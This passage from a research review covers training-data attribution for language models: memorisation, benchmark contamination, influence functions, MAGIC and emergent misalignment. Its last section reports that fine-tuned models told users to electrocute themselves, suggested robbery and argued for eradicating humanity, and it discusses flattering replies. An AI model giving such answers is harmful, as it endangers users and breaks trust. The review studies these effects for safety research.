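5. Rank the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the prompt and the answer.

In one example, an Olmo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". That exact wording appears in the training data, so the tool treats it as a single match and drops the shorter matches inside it, such as "built for the 1962 World Fair". Uncommon words like "needle" make the product in the second step smaller, so the tool is more likely to keep the match. The tool then shows ten documents that contain the wording. For most pretraining documents, a user can also open the original web page and judge whether it is reliable.

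Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. Many other pages presumably give the same date in different words, so the model might have written the same sentence if the ten documents had never existed. In another of their examples, an Olmo model correctly solved a competition problem, and one line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in the fine-tuning data. The model may have remembered the line, but since the line is correct, a model that could do the calculation might write it anyway. To find out whether a document mattered, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it or find a reliable way to estimate the result.

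Even judged by topic alone, the tool's matches were only moderately relevant on average. GPT-4o rated the documents from 0 to 3, and the five ranked highest for each answer averaged 1.5.

### Does frequency predict what a model remembers?

In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic when the numbers involved were common in their training text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that models answered factual questions less accurately when few training documents contained the relevant information. But these studies examine finished models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of frequency from other factors. A model may be able to recite a sentence that appears often in its data because of the repetition, or because the sentence is easy to predict.

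In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They trained pairs of models on the same English web text, but for one model in each pair they added book passages, biographies, test questions and other material. After removing documents that already contained these texts, they inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

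Models memorized texts better when the texts appeared more often, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger dataset. Wei and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the dataset. If so, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens should have about the same effect as 80 copies in 500 billion. The experiment is good evidence that extra data dilutes a text's effect, but two dataset sizes aren't enough to establish that the number of copies needed grows in exact proportion to the dataset.

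Memorisation also depends on when the texts appear in training. In a further set of runs, the 1-billion-weight models were given the inserted texts during only one part of training. Models given the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while those given them only in the last quarter had memorised more than models given them throughout. A researcher who has the dataset but not the training order could therefore count correctly and still make a bad prediction.

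Whether a model reproduces what it has memorized also depends on the prompt. The 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller dataset could almost always supply a missing detail from a biography that appeared 16 times in its training text, if the prompt contained most of the rest. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Its recall also differed between kinds of detail in the same biography, such as occupations and email addresses. A count of how often the whole document appears can't predict these differences.

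Experiments like these are expensive because each new question usually requires another training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten experiments in one run. They retrained an Olmo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and compared it with the original model. Each experiment altered a different part of the data, and together they changed 1.8% of it.

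This design works only if the experiments don't affect each other's results. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data for one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects. The same check did detect links between standard tests. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised the score on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. The ten experiments also had little effect on the model's general ability. The model trained with them answered 55.2% of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for the original.

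One experiment tested how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. The researchers invented facts and, every 1,000 training steps, measured the probability the model assigned to them. A program then increased or reduced the number of later mentions to keep that probability close to a planned path. By the end, the average probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. This shows that a developer can steer what a model learns by adjusting how often facts appear during training. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could predict the result from a total count of mentions, since the program kept adjusting the number of mentions based on tests of the model.

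Both projects trained each version of a model only once, so although they can compare many texts within a run, they can't show how much the results would change with a new random seed.

### Predicting test scores from the data mixture

A researcher may want to predict a model's score on a test rather than study any single passage. Scaling laws usually predict this score from the number of weights and training tokens. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) examined whether knowing more about a model's data and design improves the predictions.

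The researchers collected information on 92 open models with between 11 million and 110 billion weights, including their architecture and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in their training data. Many developers hadn't published full details of their data, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted these into the same categories. This gave good estimates of some parts of the mixture. For models whose data was known, the correlation between the share of web-like text in their writing and in their training data was 0.92.

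They then trained a statistical program to predict scores from this information and tested it on models it had not been trained on. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the tests.

| Test | Always guessing the median | Using size and token count | Using all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
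| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, with five examples) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The extra information reduced the error on every test, by between 3% and 28%. Some of this improvement comes from architecture, which the information also covered, but architectural choices unrelated to size had only minor effects. The share of code in the training data was especially informative. Models trained on more code wrote better programs but did worse on several language tests, and a share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two. Models whose writing looked more like web text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA.

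These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, and developers may be more likely to release models that turn out well. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues therefore trained small models with different proportions of code and web text. The results mostly agreed with their predictions, though one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Their analysis covers only pretrained models, but most people use models that have had further training, which may change their behaviour a great deal.

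Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tried to predict scores from word frequencies alone. For a test and a training dataset, they calculated

−Σ Q(w) log P(w), summed over the words w in the test,

where Q(w) is the word's share of the test and P(w) is its share of the training data. The result is low when words that are common in the test are also common in the data. It ignores word order completely, so it would be the same if someone shuffled every document.

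The researchers trained models with 3.36 billion weights on 60 billion tokens from each of three web datasets. On all eight tests compared, this crude measure ranked the datasets in the same order as the models' scores. To check that the match in vocabulary was responsible, the researchers varied it within a single dataset by keeping different numbers of the documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests. They trained new models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. The closer the match, the higher the models scored on those seven tests. Scores on four other tests showed no consistent trend.

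Word frequencies failed to rank the datasets correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Grammar depends on word order, which word frequencies don't capture. Because they also failed on arithmetic, researchers can't use them as a general measure of dataset quality.

### Using small models to compare datasets

Researchers with access to a dataset can also train a small model on it to predict how a larger one would behave. This works only if a change in the data affects small and large models in similar ways. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025) tested this with ten datasets, some from a single source such as Wikipedia and others chosen by automatic selection methods. On each dataset, they trained a large model with 760 million weights and several smaller ones, then measured how well the models predicted the text of six tests.

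A model with 57 million weights took 175 times less computation to train than the large one, and its prediction errors usually correlated well with the large model's. The table shows r² between the two models' errors across the ten datasets.

| Test text | r² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 |
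| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 |

A small model can show which datasets would be better for a large model even if the small model does badly on the test. On HellaSwag, small models chose the right answer no more often than chance, but their prediction errors still identified the better datasets. These errors can show that one dataset makes the right answer slightly more probable than another does, even if neither makes it probable enough for the small model to choose.

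The smallest models, with 40 million weights and 370 times less computation, predicted poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Predictions for individual questions were good for most of HellaSwag but much more variable for SQuAD, so a researcher might correctly predict a dataset's effect on the average and still be wrong about many of the answers.

If the same ratio held for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which cost about $2.75 million to train, a stand-in would cost about $16,000. But that model is more than 40 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and the experiment measured only how well models predicted text. It didn't test whether small models can show which dataset would make a large one flatter its users, which would be difficult to determine if the small models can't hold a conversation.

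### Test questions in the training data

Training data sometimes contains questions from the tests that researchers later use to evaluate the model, a problem known as contamination. A researcher with only the finished model may not notice that contamination has inflated a score, since a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or memorised it.

Even a few copies of a test question in the training text can raise a model's score. In Hubble, inserting a test question once raised accuracy on three of the tests for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The models mostly did no better on other questions from the same test, which suggests that they had memorised answers without learning the skill. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word refers to, models did worse on slightly altered versions of the questions they had seen than on unseen ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk found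 that four copies of the test questions raised the score by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies by 19.

Researchers have tried to detect training text using only the model, by checking whether it gives a passage unexpectedly high probability. Wei and colleagues tested this method by inserting passages from little-read books into the training data. Using their largest model and larger dataset, they measured how often the method ranked an inserted passage above one that was not in the training data, where chance is 50%. It did so 54% of the time for passages inserted once, 73% for those inserted 16 times, and over 99% for those inserted 64 times. The method is therefore almost useless for a passage that appears only once, whereas a search of the data can find it in milliseconds.

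*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes a version of infini-gram that needs about a twelfth of the storage of the original. It covers 83 terabytes of text, including web pages collected between January and July 2025. Searches with it showed that many important tests were heavily contaminated.

The overlap between test questions and training text varies greatly between tests. Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four datasets for 13-word runs from 12 tests. For nine of the tests, fewer than 0.3% of questions had a match in any sample. The highest share was 11%, for matches between an educational web dataset and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

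A match between a test question and the training text doesn't prove that a score is inflated. BoolQ, for example, gives the model a passage with each question, so a model that had read only the passage in training wouldn't have learned the answer. Researchers need to check what the matching text contains, and can then recalculate the score without the affected questions.

### Where counting stops working

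Exact searches miss text that someone has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, with a rival method at finding the source of code after the names in it had changed. Each changed name splits a match in two. OLMoTrace did better on very short snippets, which often contain no changed names. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it could match only fragments that many documents share, and it ranked the true source first far less often than the rival method.

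Models can also learn a fact without seeing the same sentence twice. Wei and colleagues trained models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model trained on rewordings was better at recalling details from a person's name alone than the model trained on identical copies. An exact search for any one of those sentences might find it only once, which would make the fact look rare. But training on rewordings doesn't always work, since the model couldn't answer MMLU test questions after training on reworded versions of them.

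A model can even reproduce a passage that isn't in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment on this and found that their model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although none of them appeared in its training data in that exact form. A model may therefore be able to produce a text even when a search counts zero copies of it. If a developer deletes every exact copy of a dangerous or private document, the model may still be able to write it.

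Many answers draw on more than one document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows a trace of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, in which separate fragments about her birth, her early performances and her Eurovision win match the training text. Those fragments contain the facts in the answer, but when a model reasons, the relevant documents may not contain the answer at all. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues note that earlier work found the data that most influenced reasoning was spread over many documents, which tended to describe procedures. A researcher searching for the answer to a sum would miss pages that explain the method with different numbers.

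Searching is hardest when the behaviour has no characteristic wording. Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will flatter its users. A search for "what a great idea" would find enthusiastic replies but wouldn't show how many of the ideas were bad. No phrase would find the replies that flatter by leaving out a criticism. The researcher would have to read the conversations, or have another model read them, and might still miss the data responsible if it looked harmless.

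## Can attribution methods predict how a model would change if its data changed?

Training data attribution methods estimate, without retraining the model, whether it would have answered differently without the documents that match its answer. Searching the training data can't show this. On small models and short training runs, the best method's estimates come very close to the results of actual retraining. The method has failed on a longer run, and for each question it takes several times as much compute as the training itself.

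### The first-order estimate

In a counterfactual prediction, w is the list of the training examples' importance values, and f(w) is a measurement of the model trained with them. For the actual model, every value is 1, so the measurement is f(1). Deleting an example lowers its value to 0. Attribution methods estimate how steeply f rises or falls as each value changes, and assume that the slope stays the same all the way to 0:

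f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ sᵢ (wᵢ − 1), summed over the training examples i.

Here the slope sᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to wᵢ when every w is 1. Deleting example i sets wᵢ to 0, so wᵢ − 1 equals −1 and the predicted change is −sᵢ. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it uses only first derivatives.

Suppose the training data is the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the "model" is their average, 5. The slope for each number is its distance from the average divided by three, so the slope for 9 is (9 − 5)/3, or 1.33. The predicted average without the 9 is 5 − 1.33 = 3.67, but the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The prediction is wrong because the slope changes. As the 9 loses importance, the other numbers make up more of the total, and each further reduction in its importance has a larger effect.

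The estimate is much more accurate when the dataset is large. If 100 numbers have an average of 5 and one of them is 9, its slope is (9 − 5)/100 = 0.04. The predicted average without it is 4.960, and the true one, (500 − 9)/99, is also 4.960 to three decimal places. A single document is usually a far smaller share of a language model's training data, which helps the estimate. But training consists of many steps that affect one another, so f can curve much more sharply than an average does.

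The formula predicts the effect of deleting a group of examples by adding up their slopes. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that this can be inaccurate when deleting the group would change the model a lot. They add second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, this changes the prediction for deleting the 9 from 3.67 to 3.22. In their experiments with linear models, adding second derivatives improved the correlation between the predictions and the true results.

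The formula also requires a measurement that changes smoothly. The number of flattering replies in a test jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful slope. A researcher studying flattery would have to measure something like the probability the model assigns to one particular flattering reply. Most attribution experiments measure the loss on a test question, which is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct text and falls as the model predicts that text better.

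### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, are a classic way to calculate the slopes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

Suppose a developer gives one training example slightly more importance. The model's weights shift to fit that example better, until the other examples pull them back just as hard. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the formula for this shift, per unit of extra importance:

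−H⁻¹ g

The gradient g lists how fast the example's loss rises as each weight increases. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes how strongly the whole dataset constrains the weights in each direction. Combining the shift in the weights with the gradient of the loss on a test question gives the effect on that loss.

This formula gives the same slope as before for the average of 2, 4 and 9. Suppose the loss for each number is its squared distance from the model's value. When the model's value is 5, the number 9 has g = 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 and H is 2, so the shift is 4. Each number contributes a third of the average loss, so changing its importance value has a third of this effect, or 1.33.

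Koh and Liang used influence functions to find errors in datasets and to debug models. They also used them to design attacks that made a trained model make errors by changing its training images too slightly for people to see. The theory behind the formula doesn't strictly hold for neural networks, but they found the approximation could still be informative.

The calculation is much harder for language models, because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC, which is built from much smaller tables, and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential documents tended to share abstract themes with the prompt. But a document's influence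 fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt. For example, a document that names a city and then its country might have little influence on a prompt that names the country first.

These patterns describe which documents get high scores. They don't establish that deleting those documents would have the predicted effect, and retraining a model of that size to find out would be extremely expensive. Tests on language models have also produced discouraging results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried, and give three reasons:

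- The approximations to the Hessian introduce errors that are unavoidable in such large models.
- The formula assumes that training has settled at a point where the average loss is lowest, which may not be true of fine-tuning.
- A change in the weights doesn't always produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

Better mathematics could help with the first two problems. The third is more serious for predicting behaviour, because even with a perfect estimate of the shift in the weights, we might not know what the model would do.

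### Checking predictions by retraining

The usual measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data to delete, each containing, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Use the attribution method to predict the loss on a test question after each deletion.
3. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the true loss.
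4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and true losses. A score of 1 means that the method put all the deletions in the right order, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The LDS ignores the size of the predictions. If three deletions lead to losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, a method that predicts 5, 6 and 7 still scores 1.

The score takes its name from datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula to the results, so the slopes come from real retraining. This avoids the Hessian but requires a great many training runs. In 2023, Sung Min Park and colleagues proposed TRAK, which requires less computation. It replaces the trained network with a simple linear approximation, for which influence is easy to calculate, and compresses the gradients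 to save storage. Researchers can improve TRAK's scores by averaging them over several models.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom developed, calculates the slopes exactly. It treats the training run as one long calculation and uses the chain rule to work backwards through it:

1. Calculate how the test loss depends on the final weights.
2. Load the weights as they were before the last training step, and the examples used in that step.
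3. Calculate how the importance of each of those examples affected the test loss through this step, and add the result to that example's slope.
4. Calculate how the test loss depends on the weights as they were before the step.
5. Move back one step and repeat, until reaching the start of training.

A toy model with a single number illustrates this. The number starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next example. If the examples are 10 and then 4, it goes from 0 to 5 and then to 4.5. We find the slopes by working backwards. The last step lowered the number by 0.5, so the slope for the 4 is −0.5. The first step raised it by 5, but the last step halved that effect, so the slope for the 10 is 2.5.

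Without the 10, the prediction is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, which is correct, since a number that starts at 0 and moves halfway to 4 ends at 2. Without the 4, the prediction is 5, which is also correct. Without either, the prediction is 4.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, but the actual result is 0 because the number never moves. The slopes are exact, but adding them ignores how the two examples affect each other.

Saving the weights after every step of a real training run would take too much storage, so MAGIC saves them at a few points and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. The number of saved copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

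The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the importance values changes the slopes only slightly. Raising an example's importance by 2% should then have about twice the effect of raising it by 1%. Many standard training processes aren't smooth, so the effect can change wildly with the size of the increase, and no method that adds up the effects of separate examples can predict it well.

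Developers can often make training smoother by changing the recipe, for example by adding a small constant to a formula in the training algorithm. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were enough, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

When a random 1% of an image classifier's training images were deleted, MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. Another test used Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on examples of instructions and replies. MAGIC predicted its loss on general-knowledge questions with an LDS of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. They became less accurate as the deleted share grew to 20%, as we'd expect from a formula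 that assumes constant slopes.

These results are strong evidence that the exact slopes can predict the effect of small, random deletions. But neither test involved pretraining a language model. One trained an image classifier for only about 600 steps, and the other only fine-tuned Gemma.

### One particular model or an average of many

Earlier attribution methods mostly predict how a new model would behave on average if it were trained on different data. They can't predict how far a particular run will differ from that average, so the irreducible error remains. MAGIC instead fixes every random choice to predict how a particular model would have turned out if some examples had been missing from an otherwise identical run. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution.

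Whether single-model or average attribution is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a released model gave dangerous advice wants to know about that model. A developer deciding whether to remove a dataset before the next training run wants to know the average effect, because the next run will involve new random choices. A researcher could estimate the average by applying single-model attribution to several runs, but couldn't recover the effects in each run from the average. Single-model attribution needs a completed run to work backwards through, so it can explain an existing model but can't directly predict one that hasn't been trained yet.

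### Longer training runs

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was arithmetic in four forms: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and short programs. The training text included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying. The researchers used 200 add-then-multiply problems to test whether the models could combine the operations in a new order.

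MAGIC failed on the full training run of a model with 86 million weights. The method works backwards through the run's 30,518 steps, and its intermediate numbers grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step. Even the lower rate multiplies them by about 10⁵³ over the whole run, while the usual 32-bit format can't hold numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the intermediate numbers made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one run and 0.17 for another. With just 12 retrained models for each, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

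None of the smoother training recipes tested gave stable scores for the full run while still letting the model learn arithmetic. With the stronger smoothing constants, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 under the standard recipe.

MAGIC worked well over much shorter stretches of training. The researchers took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights, trained each for another 100 steps on new text, and attributed the loss to that text alone. They checked each set of predictions by retraining 48 times, leaving out a different 1% of the new text each time.

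| Test problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS over the next 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.86 |
| 89 | 0.99 |
| 174 | 0.99 |

In one series of tests on the smaller model, the LDS fell as the stretch got longer, from between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps to 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Length can't be the only factor, since MAGIC had succeeded on the image classifier over about 600 steps. The number of examples in each step also seemed to matter, but the tests didn't separate its effect from that of length.

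Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs much less computation, which compares the gradient of each piece of text with the gradient of the test loss at a single checkpoint. Its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful text and web text among the most harmful. But its LDS was only 0.21 and 0.13 in two tests on the 152-million-weight model, and close to zero on the smaller model. A researcher who judged the method by whether its top documents seemed relevant would have been wrong to trust it.

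Even the accurate predictions concerned very small effects. Deleting 1% of the text typically changed the loss by 0.08% to about 1%. The number of problems solved hardly changed during most of these short stretches, so the predictions were about gradual improvements in loss rather than when the model acquired the skill. The scores for individual pieces of text also hardly correlated with those from other seeds, so they applied only to the run they came from.

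To measure larger effects, the researchers deleted whole categories of arithmetic text and continued training from the checkpoint where the model solved 17 problems. They ran each version three times.

| Deleted text | Problems solved afterwards (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Short programs | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |
| Random selection | 148 |

Deleting the worked examples completely prevented the model from learning the skill. Adding up MAGIC's scores would probably not have predicted this, because the average score for each category was small and changed sign between checkpoints. However, the categories with the most extreme scores, both helpful and harmful, were also the ones whose deletion did the most damage. The worked examples were the only category in the test's format, so without them the model may have failed to learn the format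 as well as the arithmetic.

### The cost of asking many questions

MAGIC must reprocess the training run for every test question, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which cost about $2.75 million to train, each question would cost roughly $8–14 million. On the small image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC take far more compute than MAGIC for a single question, but their total compute stays roughly constant as the number of questions grows.

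Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed by combining test losses. MAGIC's first step calculates how one test loss depends on the final weights. Starting instead from a weighted sum of several losses gives the same weighted sum of their scores in one pass. Researchers can then estimate the separate scores for every loss from a limited number of well-chosen sums, with one extra calculation per pass.

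The test covered 500 questions and used an image classifier and a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories. The table gives the LDS after deleting a random 1% of the training data.

| Passes through training | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (one per question) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes reduced the method's accuracy by almost half or more. The method still did better than running the same 100 passes on 100 separate questions and estimating the rest from those results, which scored 0.34 and 0.41.

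Chen and colleagues also found that the best way to recover the scores isn't the best way to predict retraining. Another version of their method recovered the image classifier's scores with a total error of only 16% after 100 passes, but its LDS was 0.34. This can happen because questions with large scores dominate the total error, while the LDS counts every question equally.

### Are the cheaper methods good enough?

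Calculating the LDS takes hundreds of retraining runs, which isn't feasible for large models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether attribution methods are useful for practical tasks, and compared them with simpler methods. It didn't test MAGIC.

One task was to choose training data that would improve a model. The researchers took a partly trained model with 1 billion weights, continued its training on 100,000 examples that each method selected, and averaged its scores on seven tests. When training continued from the later of two checkpoints, the model scored 49.8% with random examples and 50.3% with examples chosen by comparing gradients. A simple keyword search also reached 50.3% with about an eleventh of the computation, and a classifier that picks out educational text reached 50.6%. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model for three tests,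 the gradient-based methods did no better than random selection.

Another task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The researchers then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a method ranks every unsafe example above every safe one.

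| Method | Ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, an attribution method based on gradients | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The last two rows are for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The attribution method often confused a refusal with a harmful reply to the same sort of request. This would be a serious weakness in a study of flattery, where the researcher must distinguish a reply that praises a bad idea from one that politely criticises it. The method did find some of the right examples, since deleting the 30 it ranked highest and retraining made the model safer.

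Attribution did better at tracing facts, though no method was best at every task. Jiao and colleagues replaced some names in the training documents with false ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft, so that methods could not succeed by matching words. For a 1-billion-weight Pythia model, LESS found half of the relevant documents among its top 50 results, compared with 31% for keyword search and 38% for comparing the model's internal activity. But for the 8-billion-weight model, the best attribution method and the comparison of internal activity both found 63%.

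Different methods also tend to select different documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five kinds of task. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity of meaning between texts, or shared words. They tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that used the same kind of information. Across different kinds, only methods based on shared words and on meaning could predict each other with more than 65% accuracy.

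An outside researcher can therefore reach different explanations of the same behaviour by choosing different methods. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone could deliberately choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. The comparison involved no retraining, so we can't tell from it which methods are right.

### Attribution across an open dataset

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) came closest to attributing a model's abilities to a whole pretraining dataset in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They studied the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model and its training data, 1.26 billion documents after duplicates were removed. Scores for individual documents were too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 576 categories by combining 24 topics with 24 formats. They then took up to 10,000 documents from each category and calculated each category's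 average influence on four tests.

The sample contained 5.68 million documents, less than 0.5 per cent of the total. Even so, the project took about 37,000 hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $74,000 at $2 an hour. That is a small fraction of the cost of training such a model but a large sum for most outside researchers.

The clearest finding was that the categories that influenced SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's feelings and motives, were very different from those that influenced the other three tests, which covered science and general knowledge. Customer support text about literature was the most helpful category for SocialIQA, but it had a strongly negative influence on two of the other tests and a slightly negative one on the third. A researcher would be unlikely to guess this from the list of 576 categories.

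To check the scores, the researchers used unlearning, which is further training intended to remove the effect of chosen documents from a finished model. They compared unlearning the high-influence text with unlearning random text on the same topics. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-influence text, as the median of 72 comparisons.

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
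|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 |

The check supports the scores for SocialIQA, though the effect was small. The effect was close to zero for the two MMLU tests, and for ARC-Challenge the random text mattered slightly more. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining, since a model that has unlearned some material may differ from one that never trained on it. The scores are averages per document, so they don't show how much each category contributed in total, and the largest category has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest. Matlin and colleagues have started to repeat the analysis on two other open models.

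### What the methods need besides the data

Most attribution methods require access to the model or its training run as well as the training data, so outsiders can't use them with a published dataset alone.

| Method | What a researcher needs besides the data |
|---|---|
| Word matching | The model's answer |
| Influence functions | The model's weights |
| TRAK | The weights, and preferably several checkpoints or models |
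| Datamodels | The recipe, and enough computing power to retrain many times |
| MAGIC, with or without combined questions | The initial weights, the order of the data, the full recipe, and enough computing power to repeat the run several times |
| MAGIC over a short stretch | A checkpoint, the training algorithm's internal records at that point, the recipe, and the data that came next |

With a closed model, an outside researcher could only match words or compare meanings, even if the developer published all the data. The developer could run the other methods and return the scores, much as in supervised queries, but outsiders would have to trust that it ran them correctly. With a fully open model, a researcher can use influence functions straight away, and can use MAGIC over short stretches of training if the developer saved enough detail with its checkpoints.

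Some problems would remain even with more access. These methods all assume a fixed list of training examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers as it trains, and changing one example could change what it writes next. Researchers must also choose in advance which behaviour to measure. Attribution can help find the documents behind a flattering reply that someone has already noticed, but it offers no way to tell from a new dataset that a model trained on it will flatter people.

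## Can reading a dataset reveal what behaviour it will produce?

A researcher could read some of a new dataset, or have a language model read it, and judge what a model trained on it would do. Sometimes the answer looks obvious, as with a collection of replies that praise bad business plans. But two discoveries published in 2025 show that such judgements can be badly wrong. Data with one narrow fault can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, and data can pass on a preference that no reader could find in it. Forecasts that combine reading with other information do better than chance, but researchers have tested them only on small fine-tuning datasets.

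### Narrow faults with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, which researchers call emergent misalignment. On questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

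Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect also occurs with data other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer them correctly, obviously wrongly or subtly wrongly. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

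The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones. Someone reading the data would probably have predicted the opposite, since the obvious errors included advice never to see a doctor, and a reader without expert knowledge might not notice the subtle ones.

Even data without errors can lead a model to give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports an experiment with two harmless datasets. When a model was fine-tuned on one about aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers to eight test questions were misaligned. The figure was 4.5% for a dataset of scatological preferences. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on deliberately flawed code, but the experiments differed, so the comparison is rough.

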